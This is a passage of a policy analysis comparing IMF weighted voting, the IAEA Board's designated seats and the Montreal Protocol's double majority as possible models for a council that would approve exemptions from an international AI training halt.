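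*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, so it does not treat their present lead as secure. But Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will still have a little under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031, compared with 15% for China, about 5% for Europe and about 11% for everyone else. It measures compute in gigawatts, and China's share would be smaller in H100-equivalents.

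With *b* at 50% and 100 members, a 70% share of compute would give the United States 35.5% of the votes, still enough to block any request alone under a two-thirds rule. In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, a European building program would reduce the American share of compute by about nine percentage points. That would lower the American vote to about 31%, and the United States would need at least one ally to block a Chinese training run.

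## Weighted votes at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are struggling to pay their foreign debts, and its members have had weighted votes since the 1940s. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, which is enough to block the largest decisions. It would have more than twice that share under an AI agreement that divided half the votes equally and half by computing power. In 2010, the IMF's members decided on an exception that several powerful members badly wanted.

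### How the votes add up

Each of the 191 members has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDR) of its quota. The SDR is the Fund's unit of account, and its value depends on five major currencies. A member's quota determines how much it must pay into the Fund and how much it can normally borrow, so members with more votes must also pay in more.

The IMF lists the American quota as SDR 82,994.2 million, which is worth 829,942 votes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) gives the American total as 831,394. The difference of 1,452 is the number of basic votes every member gets.

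| Member | Basic votes | Quota votes | Total | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,452 | 829,942 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| China | 1,452 | 304,829 | 306,281 | 6.08% |
| Kenya | 1,452 | 5,428 | 6,880 | 0.14% |
| Tuvalu | 1,452 | 25 | 1,477 | 0.03% |

Basic votes make up almost all of Tuvalu's votes and about a fifth of Kenya's, but only 5.5% of all votes in the Fund. The United States still has 121 times as many votes as Kenya.

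The equal part was larger when the Fund began, at about 11% of the total, with 250 basic votes for each member. That number stayed the same for decades while quotas grew, and at 250 each, basic votes would now be about 1% of the total. Reforms in IMF (2008) raised the number and protected basic votes' share from then on. An AI agreement that gave each state a fixed number of equal votes, and added more for every new chip, would repeat the original mistake, and the equal votes' share would shrink much faster.

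A formula guides the size of quotas. It takes a member's share of the world total on four measures and combines them:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Openness is the money flowing in and out of a country for trade and other current payments. Variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows swing from year to year, and reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. Raising the result to the power of 0.95 slightly reduces the largest shares, and the shares are rescaled to total 100%. GDP and reserves roughly indicate what a member can contribute, while variability is meant to show how likely it is to need a loan.

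Members negotiate their actual quotas, so the formula doesn't determine their votes. China has roughly a sixth of the world economy at market prices but 6.08% of the votes. Japan, with an economy less than a quarter the size of China's, has 6.14%.

### Why a sixth is enough

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. A few, including changes to quotas, need 85% of all the votes in the Fund, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Members with a little over 15% of the votes can block these decisions, and the United States is the only member that can do so alone.

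The threshold was 80% until 1978, when the American share of the votes was slipping below 20%. Members then raised it to 85% so that the United States could keep its power to block decisions as its share fell.

Other members have to combine their votes to block a decision. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original members of the BRICS group of emerging economies, together have 14.1% of the votes, just short of a blocking minority. Indonesia, which joined the group in 2025, brings their share to 15.1%, which is enough. The 27 EU members have 25.5% and could block a decision if they agreed. The 96 smallest members make up a majority of the membership but have only 5.4% of the votes, about the same as Germany, so they cannot block a decision even together.

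In an agreement whose 100 members held all the world's chips, the same 85% threshold would let the United States block any request alone, unless members divided about 80% or more of the votes equally and the rest by computing power. China, with 10% of the chips, could never block a request alone, however large the equal share. Drafters who wanted each country to be able to block the other's training runs would have to give China that power in some other way.

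### Directors who vote for other countries

The Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, is the Fund's highest body, but it normally meets only once a year. The Executive Board does the daily work and approves loans. It has 25 directors, according to the IMF, and usually meets several times a week.

The largest members have a director each, while the rest are grouped into constituencies that share one. The campaign group Bretton Woods Project (2020) noted that two directors represented 46 sub-Saharan countries in 2020. Sub-Saharan Africa gained a third director in 2024, but its countries together still have fewer votes than Germany.

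A director casts all of a constituency's votes as one block. Tuvalu shares a director with Australia and South Korea, which together have more than a hundred times its votes. If Tuvalu opposes a loan that its director supports, its 1,477 votes still count in favor. On an AI council built this way, a state's votes could help approve a training run that the state feared.

Constituencies also help small members, because a director with staff in Washington can read hundreds of pages of loan documents every week, which few small finance ministries could do. They can also increase the influence of medium-sized states. Petróczy cites a 2006 analysis by Leech and Leech, which criticized the system for giving Belgium and the Netherlands too much influence, since each led a group of smaller countries whose votes it could cast.

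The Executive Board seldom counts votes. The chair normally judges whether a decision has enough support, and directors who see they would lose tend to state their doubts and let it pass. The voting weights still matter because everyone in the room knows them. The Fund does sometimes count votes. A poll of members in April 2026 restored Venezuela's access to about $4.9 billion at the Fund, according to *The IMF Counted Votes on Venezuela. Britain Uses a Different Rule* (Lopez, 2026).

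### More votes and less power

Petróczy asked which threshold would make each member's power match its share of the votes. The study measures power by the Banzhaf index, which is a member's share of all the deciding votes, and calculates the index for all 191 members at every threshold from 50% to 87%. There are too many combinations of members to list, so the software stores them in a compressed diagram that groups similar combinations.

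| Member | Share of votes | Power at a 50% threshold | Power at an 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.90% |
| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.05% | 2.58% |
| Kenya | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.22% |

With a simple majority, the United States has a considerably larger share of power than of votes, at the expense of the other large members. Its power index falls steeply as the threshold rises, and matches its vote share at a threshold of about 58%, where the index is 16.93%. Across all members, power matches votes best at 58% by two of the three distance measures Petróczy used, and at 59% by the other.

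The last column oddly puts the United States level with China on the decisions that only the United States can block alone. This is because the index counts all combinations of members equally, and those that reach 85% nearly always do so narrowly, so losing China would defeat them almost as often as losing the United States. Real proposals usually have the support of most members, and if every other member agrees, the United States can still block a proposal but China cannot. Coleman's power to prevent action captures this better, at 100% for the United States under the 85% threshold.

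A threshold of 58% would therefore make each member's voting power roughly match its share of the votes, but the United States could no longer block a proposal without partners holding more than 25% of the votes. About a quarter of all possible combinations of members could pass a proposal at 58%, far more than at two thirds. Mistakenly approving an exemption from a halt is usually worse than mistakenly refusing one, so drafters have a reason to choose a higher threshold even if power and votes match less well.

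A member can also gain power when its share of the votes falls. Fischer and Schotter proved in 1978 that some redistribution of votes will have this effect in any weighted system with seven or more voters. It can also happen in smaller systems. Suppose three states have 55, 25 and 20 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The first state decides every proposal alone. If the weights change to 48, 34 and 18, the largest state loses its majority and any two states can pass a proposal, so each has a third of the power. The smallest state had no power before the change, even though it had two more votes.

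In 1980 Dreyer and Schotter examined a proposed change in the Fund's voting weights and found that 38 countries would lose votes but gain power on the Banzhaf index, as Petróczy reports. A government bargaining over an AI agreement could easily fight for an extra percentage point of the vote that added nothing to its power, or give up one that mattered. It would need to calculate its power under all the proposed weights and thresholds together before signing.

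In 2006, Rapkin and Strand proposed a different remedy: requiring each decision to win a majority of the member states as well as a majority of the weighted votes. At present, nine members (the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain, Italy, India and Russia) together hold just over half the votes. Under this double majority, they would need 87 more states to pass a decision. The 96 smallest members could block any decision but could not pass one without support from larger members.

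The rule counts all states together instead of requiring separate majorities among groups such as lenders and borrowers. In an AI agreement, it would give Kenya the same say as the United States in one of the two counts, but the United States could block a decision in the other if it had enough weight.

The Fund already uses a stricter double majority to amend its founding treaty. According to the IMF, an amendment needs the support of three fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes. Three fifths is 115 states, so any 77 can block an amendment. But the rule does not apply to loans, so it does not help a small state when a powerful government wants an exception.

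### Weights that change slowly

The Fund must review its quotas at least every five years. In December 2010 the Board of Governors approved a reform that doubled total quotas and raised China's vote from under 4% to about 6%. The reform needed American consent to reach 85%, and the US Congress did not give it until December 2015. The main amendment took effect on January 26, 2016.

The next review ended without any increase. In the sixteenth, which finished in December 2023, members agreed to raise every quota by half, which leaves their quota shares unchanged. Many members wanted to adjust the shares at the same time, Context.ph reports, but they settled for a promise to develop options by June 2025. *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2025), a statement by the G-24, a group of developing countries, notes that they missed that date.

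Even the plain increase has stalled. Petróczy describes it as effective from the end of 2024, but the American quota is still at its old level. In May 2026 the Executive Board extended the deadline for members' consent by six months, to November 15, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to get approval from Congress a month before that deadline.

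Members agreed on a set of principles in April 2026. Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but no single review should change any member's share excessively (IMF, 2026). The current formula dates from 2008, and members have promised to work on a new one. Bessent also wants a new formula, though the United States and China are unlikely to favor the same one. *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (Nordquist and Christoph, 2024) describes the next review, due in 2028, as the first chance since 2010 to shift votes significantly, and points to American and Japanese reluctance to give China a much larger role.

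Part of the delay came from ordinary politics in Congress, which had little interest in the Fund's affairs. But the voting rule made that delay possible, because the member with the most votes must approve any change in the votes. A compute-weighted agreement could not work with such delays, because its weights would go out of date quickly. Intelsat's yearly recalculation, which needed no vote, would suit AI much better. The members would still have to agree on the formula at the start, and judging by the Fund's experience, they would probably find it very hard to change afterwards.

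### The exception for Greece

In spring 2010, Greece could no longer borrow at affordable rates. The euro-area governments and the Fund put together a rescue of €110 billion, of which the Fund would lend €30 billion over three years. This loan was about 32 times Greece's quota and far above the Fund's normal lending limits.

The Fund had written rules for such cases in 2002, largely to protect itself from political pressure to make huge loans to countries that could not repay them. The rules set four conditions. One was a high probability that the borrower's public debt was sustainable, and the Fund's staff could not say that Greece met it. A country that failed this condition was supposed to negotiate a debt reduction with its creditors before receiving a loan.

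European governments and the European Central Bank opposed any reduction of Greece's debt. French and German banks held a lot of it, and a default might have spread panic to Portugal, Ireland and Spain. The US government, less than two years after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, also feared contagion. The Fund's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, wanted the Fund to take part in the rescue.

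On May 9, 2010, the Executive Board approved the loan and changed the condition in the same decision. From then on, the Fund could lend to any country, even if its debt was not highly likely to be sustainable, provided there was "a high risk of international systemic spillover effects". The staff had put the change into their report on the Greek loan instead of proposing it separately. The Fund soon relied on the new rule to lend to Ireland and Portugal.

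Several directors had doubts about the loan but let it pass. According to confidential minutes that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2013, the directors for Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland asked why private creditors were not sharing the losses. Brazil's director, Paulo Nogueira Batista, said the loan might look like a bailout of Greece's lenders, mostly European banks. India's director warned that the spending cuts could start a deflationary spiral.

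The weights explain why, since the decision needed only a simple majority and the United States and the EU members together had about half of all the votes. This count is slightly inexact because directors vote for whole constituencies, and the Swiss director also cast Poland's votes. Greece did not have to abstain, and Italy's director cast its votes as part of a block. The constituencies of the four critical directors had only about a tenth of the votes, so they would have needed more allies to stop the change even under an 85% rule.

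The Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Board and works separately from the staff, examined the decision in *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016). It found that the Fund had followed its procedure for exceptionally large loans only perfunctorily, and that the rule change had bypassed the careful review such decisions normally get. The office could not find some of the documents it wanted on sensitive matters. It thought a proper debate would have made any decision more legitimate, though it did not conclude that the Board would have decided differently with more time.

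The loan itself is harder to judge. Private creditors accepted a cut of more than half the face value of their bonds in 2012, but many had been repaid in full over the previous two years, which supports the critics. But Europe had no rescue fund ready in May 2010, and a default then might have done much more damage than one in 2012. Greece finished repaying the Fund in 2022.

Equal votes might have produced the same result, because governments outside Europe also feared a second financial crisis. But the applicant's allies would have had to persuade many more of those governments. With weighted votes, the allies could rely on one another, and the states that had lived with the Fund's strict conditions in earlier crises could only complain.

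A government might make a similar request under an AI halt, saying that a rival was about to break the agreement, that its own developer needed an exempt run within weeks, and that the safety test was too demanding for an emergency. Requiring a model to pass the test before an exemption would offer little protection if the body could change the test by simple majority at the same meeting. The agreement could require a separate vote on any change to the test, by the same special majority as an exemption, and apply the change only after the pending request had been decided.

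The Board removed the exception on January 20, 2016. Under the new rules, a country with doubtful but possibly sustainable debt can still get a very large loan if its creditors help, for example by waiting longer for repayment. The Fund's staff had proposed dropping the exception in 2014, and when Congress finally approved the 2010 quota reform in December 2015, it required the US government to push for the repeal. The repeal came six days before the quota reform took effect. The United States had used its power to block the quota reform, which needed 85% of the vote, to get its way on the repeal, which needed only a simple majority.

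In March 2023 the Board loosened its lending rules again, this time for countries facing exceptionally high uncertainty. The change was widely understood to be for Ukraine, but the Board adopted it as a separate policy and approved Ukraine's loan two weeks later.

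## Seats reserved for the most advanced states: the IAEA Board of Governors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It guarantees its most advanced members a place on its Board of Governors. Thirteen of the Board's 35 members hold these designated seats, which are based on technical standing rather than a general election. Each has one vote, the same as elected members such as Niger, whereas the International Monetary Fund gives its most powerful members more votes.

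Haydn Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would follow the IAEA's model, and its drafters might copy the IAEA's reserved seats. These seats would give the United States and China a permanent voice on training exemptions without letting either decide alone.

### How the Board fills its seats

The IAEA's roughly 180 member states all meet once a year in the General Conference, but the Board has more influence over what the agency does. According to the Arms Control Association, the Board appoints the Director General, makes recommendations on the budget and approves safeguards agreements. These agreements set the rules for inspecting a state's nuclear material.

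Under Article VI of the agency's statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the outgoing Board each year designates for the next Board the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing uranium and similar source materials. The statute divides the world into eight regions, and the Board also designates the most advanced member from each region that has none of the ten. The ten now cover five regions, so the other three get one seat each, for a total of 13 designated seats.

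The General Conference elects the remaining 22 members for two-year terms. Elected members cannot run for the next term, but the Board can designate the same state every year. The table combines the regional quotas with the list in the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025).

| Region | Designated for 2025–26 | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 |
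| Latin America | Brazil | 5 |
| Western Europe | Britain, France, Germany, Netherlands | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| Southeast Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 |
| Shared between regions | None | 2 |

Italy has since taken over the Dutch place for 2026–27.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the yes and no votes, and the budget needs two thirds. If all 35 members vote, the 13 designated states are five votes short of a majority, and the 22 elected members could outvote them.

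An ordinary member still waits a long time for a seat. Around 155 states compete for the 11 seats that come up each year, so the average state would serve one two-year term every 14 years. That is much shorter than the 38 years between terms on the 15-seat AI council in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, but states in some regions wait longer than average. According to an IAEA record, African governments complained in 1997 that many of them had never served on the Board, while nearly every state in certain other regions had.

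### What "most advanced" means in practice

The statute does not define "most advanced", and governments have never agreed on a definition. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew (2026) follows their attempts through seventy years of the agency's archives.

Many governments proposed criteria that favored themselves. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, argued in 1956 that producers had a right to be on the Board. In 1977 the United States wanted to count financial contributions to the agency. Niger, which mines uranium, replied that it would be absurd for the regions with the main uranium producers to go unheard. In 1982 Spain proposed using nuclear generating capacity, a measure the agency could verify, and calculated that 20 members would qualify the following year.

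In 1988 a working group tried six formulas that counted states, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium production and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In the 1990s an expert group found fairly wide support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. Negotiators who tried to combine chips, models and researchers into one measure of AI capability would probably also fail to agree on the weights.

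With no definition of "most advanced", the Board mostly designates the same states as before. In 1957 the ten states with "most advanced" seats were Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. All ten, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, held designated seats in 2025–26. The only additions were Germany, China and one more West European state.

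Two of the designated seats have moved between countries. Brazil held the Latin American seat in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973, and each time the other country won an elected seat. In Western Europe, Belgium had a designated seat in 2024–25, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024). The Netherlands replaced it, and Belgium then won an elected seat (IAEA, 2025).

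These arrangements have more to do with custom than with technology. The Netherlands has one nuclear power plant, and Italy has operated none since 1990. South Korea exports power reactors and has more than two dozen of its own, but it has no designated seat. To get one, it would have to displace a state whose delegate helps choose the next Board.

The Board has occasionally departed from custom for political reasons. In 1977 it gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa because of apartheid, although South Africa had the continent's most advanced nuclear program and was secretly building a bomb. South Africa regained the seat after apartheid ended. Russia has kept its seat despite invading Ukraine. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called the conduct of a designated member unacceptable but acknowledged that the designation followed the statute.

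A newly important state can get a seat on the Board quickly if the other members want it there. In 1984, when China joined the agency, the Board agreed without discussion to recommend an extra designated seat. China took the seat that year, although the amendment creating it did not enter into force until 1990. By then African, Middle Eastern and South Asian governments had spent seven years asking for more elected seats.

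In 1956 India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation". India has had a designated seat since the Board first met, so it has benefited from the system it criticized. Iran, which has no such seat, has complained since 2015 about the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

### An enlargement stuck since 1999

The Board has grown much more slowly than the agency:

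| Year | Designated | Elected | Total | Members of the agency | Share on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 | 38% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 | 33% |
| 2025 | 13 | 22 | 35 | about 180 | 19% |
| 2025, with the 1999 amendment | 18 | 25 | 43 | about 180 | 24% |

On October 1, 1999, the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats. The long campaign for enlargement had been about elected seats, but five of the eight new seats would be designated, raising the designated states' share of the Board from 37% to 42%.

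The amendment has still not entered into force. Two thirds of the members must formally accept it, and Mayhew reports that only 68 of the required 120 had done so by 2025. Recently, about one member a year has accepted it, but the number required has risen slightly faster because new states keep joining the agency.

The amendment also depends on a list that assigns every member to a region. Both the Board and the General Conference must approve this list by 90% of the votes cast. If 120 states voted in the General Conference, 13 opponents could defeat it. Israel's regional assignment is the most sensitive, because Arab governments have refused to have Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group.

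The regional groups choose their own members and have no duty to accept any state. A state that no group accepts cannot run for the Board. By 2023 there were 17 such "arealess" states, including Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, which had been trying to join a group for about thirty years.

These states appeal to sovereign equality, the founding principle in the agency's own statute. Their complaint is stronger than a general objection to unequal voting rules, because they paid to join a body that promised elections and then found that their neighbors could keep them from standing. In 2023 the General Conference backed them by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions, but its resolution only encouraged the groups to be flexible.

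Kazakhstan made more progress in 2025 by nominating itself for the Far East seat that the Philippines expected to win. After hurried talks on the conference floor, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected, and the Philippines got the seat. Twelve states still have no group, and most of them have not accepted the amendment that would assign them to one.

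### How the designated states vote

On September 9, 2026, the Board voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for not complying with its safeguards agreement. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted no. Xinhua reports that 34 members could vote and that the abstainers, all developing countries, included Brazil, India and South Africa.

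The designated states therefore voted eight in favor and two against, with three abstaining. The elected members split similarly, with 15 in favor, one against and five abstaining. A government's alliances predicted its vote much better than its nuclear capacity did.

An earlier vote also divided the designated states. On June 12, 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Russia and China again voted no.

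Both votes were about punishing a state outside the designated group. The advanced states might cooperate more closely if one of them wanted an exception that the others hoped to use later.

The 2026 resolution would have failed if it had needed two thirds of the full Board, because abstentions would have counted against it. It won 88% of the yes and no votes, but its 23 supporters were one short of that threshold. An AI council of the same size with that rule would reject a training exemption that received the same votes.

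### Fuel for Australia's submarines

Australia wants an exception from the IAEA's normal inspections for the fuel in its future nuclear-powered submarines. Under the AUKUS partnership, formed with the United States and Britain in 2021, it plans to buy American submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new type designed with Britain. Their reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in nuclear weapons. No state without nuclear weapons has operated such submarines with fuel of its own.

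The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Australia to make nuclear weapons, but it does not forbid nuclear propulsion. Australia's safeguards agreement follows a standard model from the early 1970s, and Article 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards while using it for a military purpose the treaty permits. The state must first make an arrangement with the agency. It must promise not to use the material for weapons and tell the agency how much there is and what it is made of. Normal safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

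The clause limits what the agency can refuse. The agency's agreement covers matters such as timing, procedures and reporting, but not the military activity itself, and the agency cannot demand classified information about that activity. It must also give its agreement as promptly as possible. Australia could argue that the agency may negotiate these terms but has no right to reject the submarines.

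The text requires "the Agency's" agreement but does not say which body gives it. Director General Rafael Grossi has said he would send an arrangement to the Board for appropriate action, which might mean a vote to approve it or a decision to take note of it. A simple majority would be enough to approve it. Article VI would not stop Australia from voting for its own exception, and the United States and Britain also have designated seats. If all 35 members voted, the three partners would need 15 more votes to approve the arrangement, and China and Russia would need 16 more to defeat it.

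China objects that two nuclear powers would, for the first time, transfer large quantities of weapons-grade material to a state without nuclear weapons. It argues that Article 14 was never meant to allow this, and that all the agency's members should settle the question by consensus before the agency agrees to anything. Australia replies that it will receive the fuel inside sealed reactors and will not enrich or reprocess uranium, so it would have no practical way to turn the fuel into a bomb.

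The consensus procedure China proposed would greatly increase its power. China has one of the Board's 35 votes, but under consensus it could block the arrangement alone, as it could have blocked the India waiver at the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2022 it withdrew a draft resolution on AUKUS at the General Conference after failing to gather enough support.

Brazil, another designated member, has opened talks with the agency about its own submarine. Brazil and Australia each have an interest in the other getting generous terms, which would set a precedent for their own case, so they have reason to support each other even without a deal. If an AI council reserved seats for the most advanced states, many of the likely applicants for exemptions would sit on it and have the same reason to be lenient.

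The Board has not yet tested any of this decisively, and no state has completed an Article 14 arrangement. The first one will influence what later applicants can expect. Australia and the agency began formal negotiations in 2023 but had not produced a final arrangement by late 2025. Rauf (2024), in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*, listed naval propulsion among the subjects on which the Board was badly divided.

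The drafters of an AI halt should be wary of copying this clause. A government that wanted to train a military model could ask inspectors to check the amount of computing but refuse to show them what the model could do. Submarine fuel is also a physical object that can return to inspection decades later, whereas a developer can copy a model as soon as training ends.

### Industry seats elsewhere

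Three other international organizations reserve council seats for economically or technically important states and give each council member one vote. They are the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labor standards.

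| Council | Seats | Places for important states | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 35 | 13 | The outgoing Board |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | 16, for large chemical industries | Regions nominate and all members elect |
| ICAO Council | 36 | 11 for air transport and 12 for air navigation facilities | All members elect |
| ILO Governing Body | 56, of which 28 are for governments | 10, for "chief industrial importance" | The Governing Body, after advice from an impartial committee |

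A state's industry makes it a strong candidate for a seat on the OPCW or ICAO council but does not guarantee it one. Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council in 2022, lost an election to the OPCW's council in 2023, and failed to regain its ICAO seat in 2025. It has stayed on the IAEA Board, which itself designates the most advanced states as members. Elections make members more accountable, but they could leave a major AI power outside the council that decides whether its rivals may train.

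The ILO has the most careful procedure for settling which states qualify. An impartial committee must consider the question before the Governing Body decides, and a state can appeal to the full conference. The ILO's members adopted an amendment in 1986 that would abolish the ten reserved seats, but it requires ratification by at least five of the states that hold them and has never taken effect.

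### What an AI council would need

An AI agreement would first have to define "most advanced in AI". The United States and China would qualify on almost any measure, but the definition would decide who got most of the other seats. Counting chips would favor countries that host large data centers, such as the United Arab Emirates, while testing each country's best models would favor those with strong developers, perhaps including France. The Netherlands and Taiwan would qualify only if the definition included chipmaking.

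Following ICAO's approach, the agreement could reserve some seats for states with the most capable developers and others for states essential to the chip supply, then fill the rest through regional elections. This would avoid combining model capability and chip supply into a single score. A government would still know which seats it could compete for, even if it lost an argument about the value of chips relative to models.

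Reserving a further seat for the leading state in each unrepresented region, as the IAEA does, would ensure that Africa always had a seat. It might go to Kenya, but Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa would also have claims. If it went to one of them, Kenya would have to wait its turn for an elected seat. The treaty should assign every member to a region from the start, or let states without a region run for a shared seat.

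The outgoing council should not make the designations alone, because its members would be choosing their own successors, usually themselves. A technical panel could rank the candidates each year using published tests and inspected chip counts, and the full conference could confirm the list or send it back. Annual review matters more for AI than for nuclear power because a country needs many years to build a nuclear industry, while the American lead over China in AI is only a matter of months.

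The panel would still have to make judgments that governments could attack as political. Developers might also keep their best models secret, and a halt would limit new evidence about who could train the most capable one. But a mistaken ranking would do less harm here than under compute-weighted votes, because a state that wrongly gained a seat would have only one vote.

The council would need a separate rule for members that apply for exemptions. ICAO lets a state join its council's discussion of a question that especially affects that state, but without a vote, and no council member may vote on a dispute to which it is a party. An AI council could let an applicant explain its request and answer questions, then vote without it. The rule should also cover the applicant's partners. If an American company wanted to train a model in the Emirates, both governments would have an interest in approval,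 so neither should vote.

The threshold would have to account for these absences. Two thirds of a 35-member council is 24 votes. If two members are barred from voting and the requirement stays at 24, their absences have the same effect as votes against. Requiring two thirds of the remaining 33 members would lower the threshold to 22, which is fairer to the applicant but makes an exemption slightly easier to approve.

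## Separate majorities for developer and non-developer states: the Montreal Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves seats for its most advanced members but counts all votes together. An AI agreement could instead sort states into two groups, those with frontier developers and those without, and require a majority in each before granting a training exemption. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, adopted a double majority of this kind in 1990, replacing a rule much like compute weighting.

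### From shares of consumption to groups of states

The 1987 Protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Unlike most treaties, it lets a majority of its member states, called parties, tighten those limits for all of them, including those that opposed the change. The decision becomes binding about six months later.

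Under the original rule, the parties had to try for consensus first. If that failed, a decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, from parties "representing at least fifty per cent of the total consumption" of the controlled chemicals, according to the official British edition, HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. Changing the 50% cut in CFCs that the treaty already planned required two thirds of the votes and two thirds of consumption. Oddly, when the parties drew up faster cuts in March 1990, the intermediate cuts in CFCs needed the higher share of consumption, while a complete ban from 2000 needed only the lower one, as UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting* explains.

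Developing countries used about 15% of the world's CFCs in the mid-1980s, so even together they could not meet the consumption test. The heaviest users could block any tightening, but they still needed two thirds of the parties to pass one. The equivalent for AI would be approval by two thirds of the members, together holding at least half of all members' compute capacity. With 72% of the world's compute, the United States could meet the compute condition alone when voting on its own training runs, and the other members could not meet it without the United States.

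Consumption was also a poor basis for a lasting rule, because the treaty was meant to eliminate it. Developed countries stopped nearly all their CFC use in 1996, but developing countries had ten extra years to comply. If the old test had survived, it would by then have favored the states still using the chemicals. Votes based on chips could shift in the same way if a halt led some members to cut back on computing while others kept building.

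The parties dropped the test because they needed more members. In a 1991 law review article, Gallagher writes that ozone was disappearing faster than the models had predicted, and that the 1987 limits would not have repaired the damage even with full compliance. China and India wanted money and technology before they joined, and they could have undone much of the benefit by expanding production. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the bargain that followed. Gallagher links the new voting rule to the same concern for developing countries, which consumed little of the controlled substances.

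UNEP's *Report of the Legal Draft Group on Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) set out two options that negotiators had before them that March. One kept the consumption test and also required the support of two thirds of the developing parties. The other dropped the consumption test, leaving only a two-thirds vote. At their London meeting in June, the parties instead agreed that a decision would need two thirds of the votes cast, including more than half of the votes from countries covered by Article 5 and more than half of those from everyone else, according to UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*. Article 5 covers developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Developed countries kept a collective veto, but it no longer depended on how much each of them consumed.

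Of the two separate majorities the new rule requires, only the one for developed countries has any effect today. The treaty has roughly 150 developing parties and 50 developed ones. If all 200 vote, a proposal needs 134 votes. Even if every developed party votes in favor, at least 84 developing parties must too, which is already a majority of them. But without the separate requirement for developed countries, the 150 developing parties could pass a proposal on their own.

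The same would be true of almost any AI agreement with wide membership. States without frontier developers would make up nearly all the members, so no proposal could win two thirds of the total without most of them. Requiring a separate majority from each group would therefore amount to one vote per state plus a collective veto for the developer states. That veto might be needed to get the United States and China to sign, but separate majorities would give non-developer states such as Kenya no more power than a two-thirds rule alone.

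Bloc voting distorts the count further. Schouten and colleagues note that a single EU delegate can cast up to 27 votes under many treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol, 27 votes are slightly more than half of the developed group's total. The EU could therefore block a new limit by itself, while the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia could not use the separate-majority rule to block one that the EU supported.

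### A fund with equal seats

In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up the controlled chemicals. The United States at first opposed any such fund, apparently because it feared setting a precedent for more expensive environmental problems, according to Gallagher. Britain, Japan and West Germany also preferred existing aid channels. When the donors could no longer hold that position, they wanted a large role for the World Bank, which, much like the International Monetary Fund, gives more votes to countries that contribute more money. Many developing countries wanted the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to run the fund alone.

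They agreed to have the World Bank, UNEP and the UN Development Programme carry out the work, and an Executive Committee of governments decide what to pay for. From the start, UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee for the Interim Multilateral Fund* gave each group seven seats and let it choose its own members. The current rules, in UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, keep the same balance.

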